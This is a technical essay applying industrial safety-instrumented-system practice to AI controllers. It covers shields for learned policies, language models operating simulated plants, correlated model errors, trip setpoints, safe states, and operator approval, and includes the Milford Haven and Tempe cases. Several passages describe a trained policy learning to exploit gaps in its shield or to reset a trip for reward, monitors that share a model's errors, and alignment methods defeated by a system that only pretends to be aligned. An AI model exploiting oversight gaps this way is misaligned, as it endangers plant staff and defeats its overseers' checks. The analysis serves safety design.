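For the reactor, F is 0.1 a year. If the shield has a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the product is 0.0001 a year. But the shield reads the same transmitter as the policy. If that transmitter fails dangerously once in a million hours, the same rate as the trip's transmitter, and every such failure overheats the vessel, then M is 0.0088 a year, nearly 90 times the product. Including the shared steam valve, at three failures per million hours, would raise M to 0.035 a year. The shield would then reduce overheating by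 less than a factor of three, and a more thorough proof of its logic would make almost no difference.

Training can also undermine the product. The rule requires that B's imperfection does not affect how often A fails, and a policy trained together with its shield may not meet that condition. The reactor's policy gets more reward for more output, so training pushes it towards as much heat as the shield permits. If the shield permits too much in some situation, the policy will probably learn to use the excess, because it tries many actions and gets more reward for the ones that produce more heat.

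An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the shield has a gap. If it has none, the trained policy commands too much heat on one demand in 10,000. If it has one, the policy has learned to exploit it and commands too much heat on one demand in ten. On average, pA is about 0.0011, and multiplying it by the 0.01 chance of a gap gives 0.000011. The actual chance that the policy and the shield fail together is up to 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, about 90 times higher.

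The company could avoid this by training the policy in a simulator without the shield, or with a different shield from the one that protects the plant. It could also test the finished policy in simulation with the shield switched off. The test would have to use something other than the shield's own model to decide which commands were dangerous, because that model would approve every command in the gap. The company would have to repeat the test each time it retrained the policy with the shield on.

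### Errors that AI models share

Developers often use one AI model to check another. Language models have also made writing programs so cheap that people are again experimenting with many versions of the same program, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Both practices depend on the models making different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. This avoids treating two good models as correlated merely because both are usually right. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, so a developer who pairs the two best models may get two with similar errors. The paper acknowledges that better models may agree more partly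 because they prefer wrong answers that are closer to the truth.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even stronger agreement on a benchmark of Colombian law. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. If errors were unrelated, a majority vote of 15 models that were each right only 70% of the time would be right about 95% of the time.

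Beta measures how often two failures coincide, while these percentages measure how often two models that have already failed give the same answer, so they are not beta factors. Exam questions also tend to include tempting wrong options, which may raise the rate of agreement. Still, the results make it hard to defend the assumption that two language models fail independently.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, look for shared causes of failure among AI safety methods. They note that if ten methods each have a 0.1 probability of failing, the probability that all ten fail is one in 10 billion when the failures are independent and 0.1 when they are perfectly correlated. They assess seven methods against seven conditions that could defeat them, such as a sudden jump in capability or a system that only pretends to be aligned.

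Training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and training a strong model on a weaker model's answers are three of the methods cheap enough for ordinary use. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions, and the two that rely on another AI are also vulnerable to collusion between systems. Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which alters a model's internal activity, have fewer vulnerabilities in common. Dung and Mai believe that together these two methods would protect against almost all the conditions, if developers can combine them.

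Dung and Mai's analysis resembles the failure analysis recommended in process industry guidance, but it is based on argument rather than measurement. They call it exploratory, and their table and discussion are inconsistent about whether representation engineering is prone to dangerous generalisation. They mark each weakness as present, absent or unclear, so nobody can calculate a joint failure probability from their table.

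### Checking a language model that runs a plant

A simulated chemical plant allows a more direct comparison between a check that shares the controller's weaknesses and checks that do not. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulates a plant in which a reactor turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen, and a distillation column purifies the acetone. The plant has eight control loops, 22 alarms, five pumps with standby spares, and 11 interlocks. A language model does part of an operator's job. When the monitoring system detects a fault, the model can change a control target, reduce the feed or start a spare pump, but it cannot bypass an interlock.

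The researchers ran 20 scenarios with one to three faults each, such as a failed pump or a leak. Without the language model, 18 of the scenarios ended in a plant stop. The researchers then tested four models with five levels of checking. At the lowest level, the plant carried out any permitted command. At the judge level, a second call to the same model reviewed the proposed action. The simulation level tried out the action for 30 minutes on an exact copy of the plant. The rules level used an ordinary program to check whether the model had cited real readings, named the hazard, followed the procedures and stayed within its authority. The last level combined the rules with a simulation.

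The table gives the number of plant stops in 20 scenarios. GPT-5 nano appears twice because the researchers also tried letting it act again every five minutes while a fault lasted.

| Model | No check | Judge | Simulation | Rules | Rules and simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
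| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

For Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, the rules cut the number of stops from 13 to 7, while the judge raised it to 15. Vyas and Mercangöz point out that a judge from the same model may make the same errors as the model it reviews. The other models benefited much less. The judge made no difference to Qwen3 8B or Mistral 7B, and the rules added one stop for Qwen3 8B.

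The researchers ran each combination only once per scenario, so differences of one or two stops, including the one between 13 and 15, may be chance. The improvement from 13 to 7 is less likely to be chance, but it did not come only from blocking bad actions. In the four scenarios with a single failed pump, Llama did nothing when it was unchecked, so there was no action to block. With the rules, it started the spare pump within two and a half minutes. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that the structured record the model had to fill in, and the feedback on it, may have guided the model towards a useful command.

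Some of the mistakes look like the shared misconceptions in Knight and Leveson's programs. In extra trials on some of the hardest scenarios, GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini both kept proposing to pump more liquid out of a drum that was already draining. Giving them more information about the process did not reliably correct the mistake. All the models in the study are small, and the strongest current models may well make fewer mistakes.

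Most of the plant stops were interlocks working as designed, so the table mainly shows how often the language model failed to prevent a demand on the interlocks. It contains no estimate of accidents. The simulated clock was also paused while the model and the checks ran. With Mistral 7B, the average decision took nearly seven minutes when the simulation check was included, which is about how long the plant kept running after its reflux pump failed.

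The interlocks are idealised because they read the true state of the simulated process, so no sensor fault affects them. In one scenario, the control system's pressure reading is 1.2 bar too low, but the first high-pressure interlock still acts at a true 4.0 bar. If it shared the faulty transmitter, it would not act until the true pressure reached 5.2 bar. The simulation check is also idealised, because it uses an exact copy of the plant and so has no modelling error. Vyas and Mercangöz treat valves more realistically. When the hydrogen vent has lost most of its capacity, it opens only a fifth of the way even if an interlock commands it fully open.

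## Choosing the trip point and the safe state

An independent trip is no help if it acts too late, or if it takes the process to a state that is itself dangerous. Engineers settle both matters in a safety requirements specification, which guides the design and later serves as the yardstick for checking the finished system. For the reactor's trip, the main entries might read:

| Entry | Reactor's trip |
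| --- | --- |
| Measured variable | Pressure in the vessel, from the trip's own transmitter |
| Threshold | 8.6 bar |
| Action | Close the second steam valve |
| Response time | Pressure stops rising within 7.5 seconds |
| Safe state | No steam enters the jacket |
| Loss of power | The valve closes |
| Reset | The valve stays closed until an operator resets it |

According to *IS/IEC 61511-2*, the trip point has to lie outside the normal operating range and below the value at which the hazard begins, with an allowance for the system's response and measurement accuracy. The specified action should state how far and how fast the flow must fall, rather than just "shut off the steam", because this affects the choice of valve. Some heating duties only need the flow cut below 10% within a minute, while other processes need a tight seal within seconds. Actions that are useful but not needed for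 safety, such as closing the feed to make the restart easier, should stay outside the safety function, because each added part makes it harder to show that the function meets its PFD.

### Process safety time

How fast the trip must be depends on the process safety time. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 defines this as the time from a failure in the process or its control system to the hazardous event if the safety function does not act. According to Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511*, it is a property of the process alone.

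Suppose the reactor is at 8 bar when the policy opens the steam valve fully, and the pressure then rises by 0.15 bar a second. It reaches the vessel's limit of 10 bar after 13.3 seconds, which is the process safety time. The pressure takes 4 seconds to reach the trip point of 8.6 bar, which leaves 9.3 seconds for the trip to work. A trip that took 12 seconds would be too late, even though 12 seconds is less than the process safety time.

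Marszal, who sits on the IEC 61511 committee, makes the same complaint in the Kenexis podcast. In his example, a cooling pump fails. The coolant keeps flowing for a while, the reactor warms slowly through its normal range, and the heat then has to pass through the metal pocket that holds the thermometer. Minutes may go by before the safety function can detect anything. He said in January 2025 that the standard's next edition would base the requirement on a "maximum equipment response time", which starts only when the sensor has reached the trip value. Some engineers, including Dearden (2022) in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, already call this shorter interval the "process safety time", so anyone who reads that term in a plant's documents should check which event starts the interval.

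### Where to set the reactor's trip

The trip's transmitter may read up to 0.2 bar low, so the true pressure can be 0.2 bar above the setting when the trip starts to act. The pressure then keeps rising until the trip takes effect. Marszal's rule of thumb is that a valve closes at about one inch a second, while a transmitter or a logic solver typically takes 0.1 to 0.3 seconds. Suppose the reactor's transmitter takes 0.3 seconds, its logic solver 0.2 and its four-inch steam valve 4. Steam already in the jacket raises the pressure for another 3 seconds, which makes 7.5 seconds in all. The setting then has to satisfy:

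trip setting ≤ 10 − 0.2 − (rate of rise × 7.5)

| Rate of rise (bar a second) | Rise during the response (bar) | Highest setting (bar) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.375 | 9.425, or about 9.4 |
| 0.15 | 1.125 | 8.675, or about 8.7 |

The specification rounds the lower figure down to 8.6.

An engineer who chooses the trip point from the plant's records may set it too high. Suppose the records show that the pressure has never risen faster than 0.05 bar a second under the policy, although a fully open valve can produce 0.15. Using the recorded rate, the engineer would set the trip at 9.4 bar. If the policy then opened the valve fully, the pressure could reach 10.7 bar even with every part of the trip working as designed. The trip would fail on every demand of this kind, whatever PFD the formula gave. If all of the policy's 0.1 overheatings a year were this fast, only the relief valve would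 protect the vessel, and the vessel would burst 0.001 times a year, 100 times as often as the company tolerates.

The calculation therefore has to use the fastest pressure rise the equipment permits. The engineer has to work this out from the highest steam pressure, the size of the control valve and the most reactive feed the plant can receive. If the pressure rises faster as the mixture gets hotter, the calculation needs the highest rate anywhere below 10 bar. Records of a learned policy's usual behaviour are not enough, because retraining or an unfamiliar reading can make the policy send a command it has never sent before. A software limit on how far the policy may open the valve justifies a higher trip point only if the limit itself qualifies as a safety function. A restriction in the steam pipe that held the rise to 0.05 bar a second would justify a trip point of 9.4 bar.

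Valves also slow down with age. At 0.15 bar a second, the pressure takes 9.3 seconds to climb from 8.6 to 10 bar. Measurement error can use up 1.3 seconds of that, which leaves 8 seconds for a response that takes 7.5 when the equipment is new. Dearden suggests assuming that valves in clean service slow by 2% a year. The steam valve would then use up the spare half second in about six years. At 10% a year, the default for equipment that may foul, that would take 15 months. The proof test should therefore time the valve as well as check that it closes.

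Many engineers require the response to take no more than half the available time. For the reactor, that would mean a trip point of 7.75 bar or lower. Dearden calls the rule somewhat arbitrary, because over ten years it amounts to assuming that the equipment's response time grows by a tenth of its original value every year. Marszal sees no need for the rule either.

A company may also delay the trip to give the control system a chance to recover first. Gould (2025) describes such time-delayed trips for plants that take a long time to shut down and restart. The delay counts as part of the response time. A three-second delay would lower the reactor's highest trip setting from 8.675 to 8.225 bar, so the company would give up some pressure range for the chance that the policy corrects its own mistake.

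### Loss of power and latching

A spring closes the reactor's trip valve when the power fails. The valve can still stick open, so Marszal dislikes the common term "fail-safe" for this design. The standard instead distinguishes functions that act when they lose power (de-energise-to-trip) from functions that need power to act (energise-to-trip).

Most plants prefer the first kind, but sometimes a false trip does too much damage. In the Kenexis podcast, Marszal gives the example of a hydrocracker, a refinery unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter fuels. If its reaction runs away, a valve has to open and vent the reactor to the flare. Venting by accident can damage equipment, so many refineries use a spring to hold the valve closed and compressed air to open it. If the air supply fails, the valve cannot open. Under the current clause, which Marszal reads out in another Kenexis episode, the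 plant must detect a lost supply or a broken circuit and raise an alarm. One method is to monitor the wire with a current too small to move the valve. The 2003 edition also required a backup supply, but the 2016 edition only suggests one in a note.

A shield that corrects commands resembles an energise-to-trip function, because it can act only while it is running. If its computer stops, the steam valve may stay where the last command left it. The designers can add a watchdog timer, a simple circuit that closes the valve when approved commands stop arriving. They then have to include the watchdog and its wiring in the reliability calculation.

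The trip also latches, so the steam valve stays closed even after the pressure has fallen below 8.6 bar. Without the latch, the valve would reopen while the policy was still commanding full steam, and the reactor would heat up and trip again. According to *IS/IEC 61511-2*, restarting should normally require a manual action by the operator. Some plants use valves with a handle that somebody has to lift at the valve itself. Marszal allows for automatic resets where the safe state becomes dangerous if it lasts too long. This could happen in the reactor if the mixture solidified as it cooled and plugged the inlet of the relief valve.

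Shields usually have no latch, so the policy regains control as soon as its command passes the check again. Production continues, but the policy can make the same mistake every few minutes, and nobody may look for the cause unless they notice the pattern in the shield's log.

### A shield that always keeps a way to stop

The reactor's trip compares the pressure with a limit that engineers calculated in advance for the worst case. A shield repeats the calculation for each command, using a model of what could happen next. It can be more permissive while the pressure is steady and stricter while the pressure is rising, and it can substitute a smaller valve opening so that the batch continues.

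*Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff) describes such a shield for a robot arm that shares a table with a person. Every 200 milliseconds, a learned policy chooses a new position for the arm's joints. Every 4 milliseconds, the shield checks one short step towards that position, followed by braking to a full stop. It calculates all the space the arm would pass through and all the space the person could reach before the arm stops. If the two do not overlap, the arm takes the step. Otherwise, it carries out the braking manoeuvre that the shield verified for the previous step.

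The proof is by induction. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe. The shield permits a step only if the arm will still have a verified way to stop afterward, so the arm always has one, whatever the policy chooses.

The calculation resembles the one for the reactor. It assumes that no part of the person moves faster than 2 metres a second, the figure in the standard ISO 13855, which corresponds to the fastest pressure rise. It also assumes that sensors can locate the person's joints within a known error, which corresponds to the 0.2 bar of measurement error. Braking as hard as the motors allow lets the arm work close to the person, because one of the arm's joints turning at full speed then stops in a little over 0.2 seconds, during which a hand could move about 45 centimetres. With the gentler limits that the arm uses for ordinary motion, stopping would take about 1.1 seconds and the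 hand could move 2.3 metres.

A punch is faster than 2 metres a second, so the guarantee doesn't cover every movement a person can make. It also means only that the arm will be at rest before any contact, so a person can still walk into the stationary arm. Thumm and Althoff tested the shield in simulation, with recordings of real human movement.

Frequent hard braking is unpleasant for people and wears out the robot. In 2023, Thumm and colleagues reduced these stops by adding a layer above the shield that replaces actions before the shield has to brake. It checks whether completing the policy's action and then stopping might trigger the shield. If so, it tries random alternatives until one passes, or looks for a safe position close to the intended one. If it finds nothing, it uses a neutral action such as standing still. The shield stays active throughout. They also tried penalising the policy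 for each hard stop. A small penalty had no effect, while one ten times larger made the policy neglect its task to avoid triggering the shield.

The same rule could be applied to the reactor. The policy sends a command every 5 seconds, and stopping a pressure rise takes another 7.5 seconds. The shield would therefore permit a command only if the pressure could rise at the resulting rate for 12.5 seconds without passing 10 bar. At a reading of 9 bar, with an allowance of 0.2 bar for error, it could accept any rise up to 0.064 bar a second. The fixed trip would already have shut off the steam at 8.6 bar.

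The company can't use that extra range while the trip remains in place, because the shield has to keep the pressure below 8.6 bar to avoid losing the batch. To use it, the company would have to raise the trip setting and rely on the shield for fast rises. The shield would then be a safety function, and its model would be part of the safety case. With the current trip setting, the shield can still prevent many unnecessary trips.

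### A gate for a language model's targets

A looser kind of look-ahead has appeared in process control. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) simulated a 40-stage column that separates two liquids. Every five minutes, a language model proposed target purities for the products at the top and bottom. A conventional controller, not the language model, then moved the valves to reach those targets.

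Before a proposal took effect, a program that Rosenthal calls a gate copied the current state of the simulated column and ran the copy 30 minutes ahead with the proposed targets. It tested the result against nine constraints covering purity, liquid levels, physically possible flows and valve range. If the copy broke any of them, the gate blocked the proposal, kept the last targets it had accepted, and recorded which constraint had failed and by how much. If the gate blocked a proposal before it had accepted any targets, the run ended.

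The gate helped most with one mistake by the language model. When the feed rose by 20%, product purity drifted, and the model sometimes took the drifted value for the new target. The controller followed, the purity drifted further, and the model lowered its target again. This happened in six of ten runs at one operating point. Rosenthal measured each run by adding up the deviation from the original purity targets over an hour. The gate cut the worst total at that operating point from 11.46 to 0.774, and at a second operating point from 9.48 to 0.604.

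The gate did not bring the column back to its targets. It accepted each early step of the drift because that step was harmless for the next 30 minutes. By the time it blocked a proposal, the last accepted target had drifted too. In a test without the gate, adding one instruction to the prompt removed the mistake from all ten runs. The median error was 0.126, compared with 0.486 with the gate and the old prompt. Such an instruction addresses only a mistake that somebody has already noticed, so it does not replace the gate.

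Most of the gate's blocks had little to do with this drift. Of the 590 blocks in the main trial, 534 concerned the upper limit on the purity of the top product. That limit was 0.99, the same as the operating target. After many disturbances, the conventional controller settled between 0.00004 and 0.0006 above the target. This is normal for a controller, but it broke the limit. At one operating point, all 50 runs ended at the first proposal, even though it was exactly the specified target.

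Of the 590 blocks, Rosenthal counted 318 that replaced a worse target with the specified one and 51 that ended the run because no earlier target was available. In the other 221, the gate blocked the specified target and then applied the same target as its fallback.

Those 221 blocks expose a weakness in the fallback. The gate had accepted the fallback earlier, when the column was in a different state, and did not check it again before using it. The robot shield verifies its braking manoeuvre from the state in which the arm would start to brake. It also starts with the arm at rest, so it has a fallback from the start.

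Rosenthal proposes moving the operating target slightly inside the limit, by about as much as the controller overshoots, but has not tested this. Process engineers would have avoided the problem because their guidance puts the trip value outside the normal operating range. The reactor's policy would cause the same problem if the company gave it a pressure target of 8.6 bar. Even with a target of 8.5 bar, small fluctuations would make demands on the trip much more frequent.

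Like the simulation check that Vyas and Mercangöz tested, the gate used an exact model of the plant to predict what would happen. With an imperfect model, the company would need a wider margin between target and limit, and the gate might miss real violations as well as report false ones.

### When stopping is not safe

All these fallbacks depend on the system having a safe state it can reach. The reactor can reach one by closing the steam valve, provided the mixture cools once the steam stops. If concentrated feed could keep the reaction going on its own heat, the trip would need a different action, such as injecting a chemical that stops the reaction. Instrumentation Tools' *What is Safe state* points out that some processes are safe only while they keep running, and others have to pass through several stages before they reach a safe state.

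A robot arm on a table stays where it is when its brakes engage, but a two-legged robot balances by constantly adjusting its joints and falls over if it loses power. An ordinary emergency stop button could drop the robot onto the person who pressed it.

Existing standards do not cover this. According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, the one for driverless industrial trucks excludes such robots, and the one for industrial robots does not cover the risks of moving around. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will apply to industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", whether they balance on legs or wheels, in workplaces closed to the public. It was a working draft in June 2025, according to ISO (2025), and by June 2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft and had begun consulting on it. A parallel European project, DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1*, started in January 2026. A second part, on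 installing these robots in a workplace, is to follow.

One possible safe state is a kneeling position in which the robot stays stable without power. But kneeling takes time, and the robot has to keep its balance on the way down. Suppose a robot 1.7 metres tall needs three seconds to kneel, and people may approach at 2 metres a second. To keep everyone out of reach if it falls, the robot has to start kneeling while the nearest person is still 7.7 metres away, so in a busy warehouse it would spend much of the day kneeling.

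### What a backup controller has to prove

It takes very little evidence to show that a spring will close a steam valve, but a program that makes a robot kneel is itself a controller, and the safety case depends on that program as much as on the monitor that calls it.

The backup's designers have to show that it reaches the safe state from every condition in which it might take over. For the walking robot, these include being pushed in mid-stride, with the most slippery floor and the hardest push that the specification allows. The robot must also stay within safe limits on the way to the safe state. The generalised shield of Thumm and colleagues requires a safe state that the robot can reach from any state and remain in indefinitely. Kneeling could qualify, but standing still does not, because it needs active balance. If the backup can recover only from some conditions, the monitor has to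 hand over while the robot is still in one of them, as in Simplex, with an allowance for measurement error and switching delay.

Designers also have to show that the backup will still have a battery, working motors and a way to sense which way is up after the fault that triggers it. If it shares a balance sensor with the learned policy and that sensor fails, the backup won't be able to keep the robot upright either. The robot could carry a second sensor and a second battery, but most designs can't carry a second pair of legs. Some faults will therefore have no safe response, and the only protection against them is to keep people out of the robot's reach.

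Whether the backup works when needed can depend more on how often it is tested than on how long it has to run. Suppose it fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours of operation. The chance that it fails during three seconds of kneeling is about one in 12 million, and during an hour of standing while the robot waits for help, one in 10,000. But the backup may already be broken when it takes over. If hidden faults arise at the same rate and the robot tests the backup once a day, by kneeling at the end of its shift, the average chance that it is already broken is 24 / (2 × 10,000), or about one in 830. Testing it by kneeling at every break would reduce that chance. A backup that takes over only in emergencies might go untested for months, and after 90 days without a test the chance that it no longer works would be about one in five.

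## Deciding what to leave to operators

An operator who sees trouble early can often correct it before a trip has to act. IEC 61511 allows for this but limits how much risk reduction a plant may credit to a person who answers an alarm. A plant that needs more can add an automatic function, or it can treat the alarm, the person and the equipment the person uses as one safety function and show that the whole chain is reliable enough. People are rarely reliable enough for a job as demanding as the reactor's trip, so in practice automatic equipment does it.

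### What an alarm is worth

Under *IS/IEC 61511-2*, a plant may claim a risk reduction factor of up to 10 for an operator's response to an alarm without designing that response to the standard. The operator needs a written description of what to do, enough time to do it, and training.

The alarm also can't use the trip's sensor. If losing control would create a demand on the trip, the alarm can't use a sensor that the control system relies on either, because one faulty reading could then cause the hazard and keep the alarm from sounding, as with the shared level sensor described earlier.

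An ordinary pressure alarm on the reactor would give the operator too little time to respond. If it sounded at 8.3 bar while the pressure was rising by 0.15 bar a second, the operator would have two seconds before the trip acted at 8.6 bar. The alarm may be useful, but it cannot be credited as a safeguard.

The learned alarm predictor described earlier would give ten minutes' warning. Suppose the team could justify using it and credited it with the full factor of 10 against both causes of overheating. Demands on the trip would fall from 0.2 to 0.02 a year, and the trip's required PFD would relax from 0.005 to 0.05, only SIL 1. This would save the plant a lot of testing, which gives the team a reason to be generous with the credit. But if operators missed half the warnings, the vessel would burst 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.00005 times a year, five times the tolerable rate.

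Relying on people can also make an accident worse. According to the guidance, staff may gather near the equipment to investigate the first symptoms, so the hazard assessment should count them among those at risk.

### When the operator becomes part of the safety system

If a plant claims a risk reduction factor above 10, the safety function includes the sensor, the alarm display, the operator's response and whatever the operator uses to end the hazard. The 2003 text from the Bureau of Indian Standards requires the plant to specify how reliable the operator's action must be and to include dangerous human failures in the calculation.

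Suppose the reactor's team wants the alarm and operator together to reduce risk by a factor of 20, which is a PFD of 0.05. If the alarm's transmitter, electronics and valve are as reliable as the trip's and are tested yearly, they contribute 0.018. That leaves 0.032 for the operator, who may fail to respond correctly to at most one warning in 31. To replace the trip, the alarm and operator would need a combined PFD of 0.005. Even with perfect equipment, an operator who missed one warning in ten would let the vessel burst 20 times as often as the company tolerates.

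An operator can also become part of the safety instrumented system when the trip itself has a fault. Suppose the trip's transmitter detects its own failure, and the plant relies on the operator to close the steam valve in response. The alarm that reports the fault is then part of the safety instrumented system too and must be independent of the control system. If the operator only has to call a technician, the alarm may stay in the control system, but the plant must test it and manage changes to it along with the rest of the trip.

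### Stopping and restarting

The 2003 text requires a manual way to operate the trip's valve independently of the logic solver, unless the safety requirements specification directs otherwise. On the reactor, an emergency stop button would cut power directly to the second steam valve, so it would work even if the logic solver had frozen. A button that only switched off the policy would not be enough, because the control valve might stay open.

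Restarting is more restricted. The manual reset that releases the latched trip should do nothing while the pressure is still above 8.6 bar, or it would amount to a bypass. According to the text, designers should also minimise the need for operators to bypass the system or select options while the unit is running. Where operators must do so, the design should protect against mistakes, for example by asking for a second confirmation.

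The reason for treating the two decisions differently is the cost of getting each one wrong. Suppose a needless stop costs the company $20,000 for a lost batch, and a burst vessel costs $50 million. Stopping is then the cheaper choice whenever the chance of a burst is above one in 2,500. An operator who is 99% sure that everything is fine should still stop, but few people under pressure to produce would see it that way. A trip set in advance removes the decision from that moment. (Where a sudden stop is itself dangerous, as with a walking robot, the comparison changes and the specification has to say so.)

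A learned policy should have no access to the reset. Its reward rises with output, so if it could reset the trip during training, it would probably learn to do so as soon as the valve closed.

### The alarm flood at Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, reports that a control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, and that the control panel graphics gave no proper overview of the process. So many alarms sounded during the emergency that the operators responded less effectively, and there were attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The regulator also blames poor maintenance and a plant modification that nobody had assessed,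 so better alarms alone might not have prevented the accident.

An alarm can meet every condition for credit and still be of little use when many others sound at once. Suppose an operator needs 30 seconds to read, understand and act on each alarm, and so can handle 20 in ten minutes. If 100 alarms sound in those ten minutes, in no useful order, the operator has a one in five chance of reaching the critical one in time, whereas the plant may have assumed nine in ten.

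The upset that threatens the vessel also sets off other alarms, so the operator has to respond during an alarm flood. A reliability figure from quiet days, when alarms sound one at a time, therefore overstates the risk reduction that can be credited to the operator. The reactor's trip responds to the pressure in the same way however many alarms are sounding.

The false valve indication would be just as troublesome for a learned policy. If the control system wrongly shows both the policy and its human supervisor that a valve is open, neither can correct the other.

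### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's automated system was driving, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The car, a Volvo XC90, had a factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving.

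The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the companies' two reasons for disabling the Volvo equipment. The Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other, and the brake module had no way to prioritize commands from two systems.

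When Uber's own system detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second in case of a false alarm and to let the operator take over, but it did not alert the operator to the emergency. If its maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after that second, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, rather than braking hard to soften the impact.

This table combines the recorded events with the results of Volvo's later simulation of its own equipment:

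| Seconds before impact | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Uber's system detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a bend, and an attentive driver could be expected to see her |
| 2.5 | In the simulation, the Volvo system warns the driver |
| 1.4 | In the simulation, the Volvo system starts to brake |
| 1.2 | Uber's system recognises an emergency and starts its one-second wait |
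| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | Uber's system sounds an alert |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |
| 0 | The car hits the woman at 39 miles an hour |

Uber's system tracked the woman for more than four seconds before it detected the danger. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it could not infer that she was crossing the road.

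The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB names this failure to monitor as the probable cause, but it also calls such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. The company had removed the second operator from its cars about five months before the crash, and supervisors rarely reviewed the video from the camera facing the remaining one.

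Uber met some of the conditions for alarm credit. It had a trained operator and a written procedure, which was to keep both hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. But its alarm did not leave time to respond, because the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and react, but would have had to see her without an alert.

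In Volvo's simulation, the factory braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement, and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real equipment might have done worse. Still, the braking did not depend on anyone paying attention. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and left the Volvo braking on. It also put a second person back in each car and gradually removed the one-second wait.

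### Watching and approving a learned policy

The same conditions apply to a person who supervises the reactor's policy. If the policy opens the steam valve fully at 8 bar, the process safety time is 13.3 seconds, and closing the trip valve and using up the steam in the jacket takes up 7 of those seconds. An operator who was only watching would have about six seconds to notice, decide and press the stop button, which is too little time to credit the operator with any risk reduction.

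Requiring approval stops a command from taking effect until the operator agrees, but nobody could examine each command properly. The policy sends one every five seconds, which is 5,760 in an eight-hour shift. If it causes overheating once in ten years, each time through a single bad command, one command in 63 million is dangerous. An operator who approved all of them would almost never be wrong.

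The company could ask the operator for approval only when a monitor flags a command as unusual. If it flagged 0.25% of commands, the operator would get about 14 alerts a shift. If one flagged command in 1,000 were dangerous, the operator would see a dangerous one about once every 70 shifts, after dismissing nearly 1,000 harmless ones. Raising the monitor's threshold for flagging commands would reduce the number of alerts, but the monitor might then miss a dangerous command.

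Operator approval is more credible when decisions are slow. The operators in Yokkaichi, who at first entered the learned policy's recommendations by hand, were used to making one adjustment about every 15 minutes. At that pace, an operator makes about 32 decisions a shift and has time to check each one against other instruments. If the operator is busy, the valve stays where it is, which is usually safe, but not if concentrated feed has arrived and the steam needs to be cut. The operator also needs information from outside the policy, because an operator who sees only the policy's readings and its explanation of them will tend to share its mistakes.

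A company could measure how much credit its reviewers deserve by slipping dangerous commands into a simulator exercise. To show with 95% confidence that a reviewer misses at most one in ten, the reviewer would have to catch 29 in a row. If all 29 came in one afternoon, the reviewer would be expecting them and the result would be optimistic, so it would be fairer to spread them over several months of routine work.

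An operator who approves commands on the control system's screens counts as a control-system layer, and the team may credit only one such layer against the policy's failures. It can therefore credit either the operator or a shield on the same computer, but not both.

### Language models in the operator's role

Some developers now propose to hand the operator's job to a language model. Alhazmi (2026), in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, tested this on the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant. Conventional control loops ran the plant, hard limits in the simulation shut it down, and the model worked between the two. An alarm or a check every two hours triggered the model, which received a summary of the measurements, trends and margins to each limit.

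The model then returned a diagnosis and proposed one action: changing a control target, switching on a protective component that engineers had already built, starting an approved procedure, doing nothing, or shutting the plant down. It could not move a valve directly. A separate program checked each proposal against fixed limits and, for changes to targets or control components, against a six-hour simulation. The model had no special training for the plant, but it could test an action in the simulator before proposing it.

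There were 13 scenarios, each run three times with different measurement noise. In five, the basic control loops could cope alone. In another five, they always let the plant trip. The last three asked for a change in product grade that the loops could not achieve. The diagnosis column in this table counts a run as correct if any of the model's answers during it was right:

| Added to the basic control loops | Trips in 39 runs | Correct diagnosis | Model cost per run |
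| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 15 | – | – |
| Engineered advanced control | 0 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high reasoning effort | 0 | 85% | $2.32 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low reasoning effort | 1 | 82% | $1.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2 | 77% | $0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 | 74% | $0.07 |

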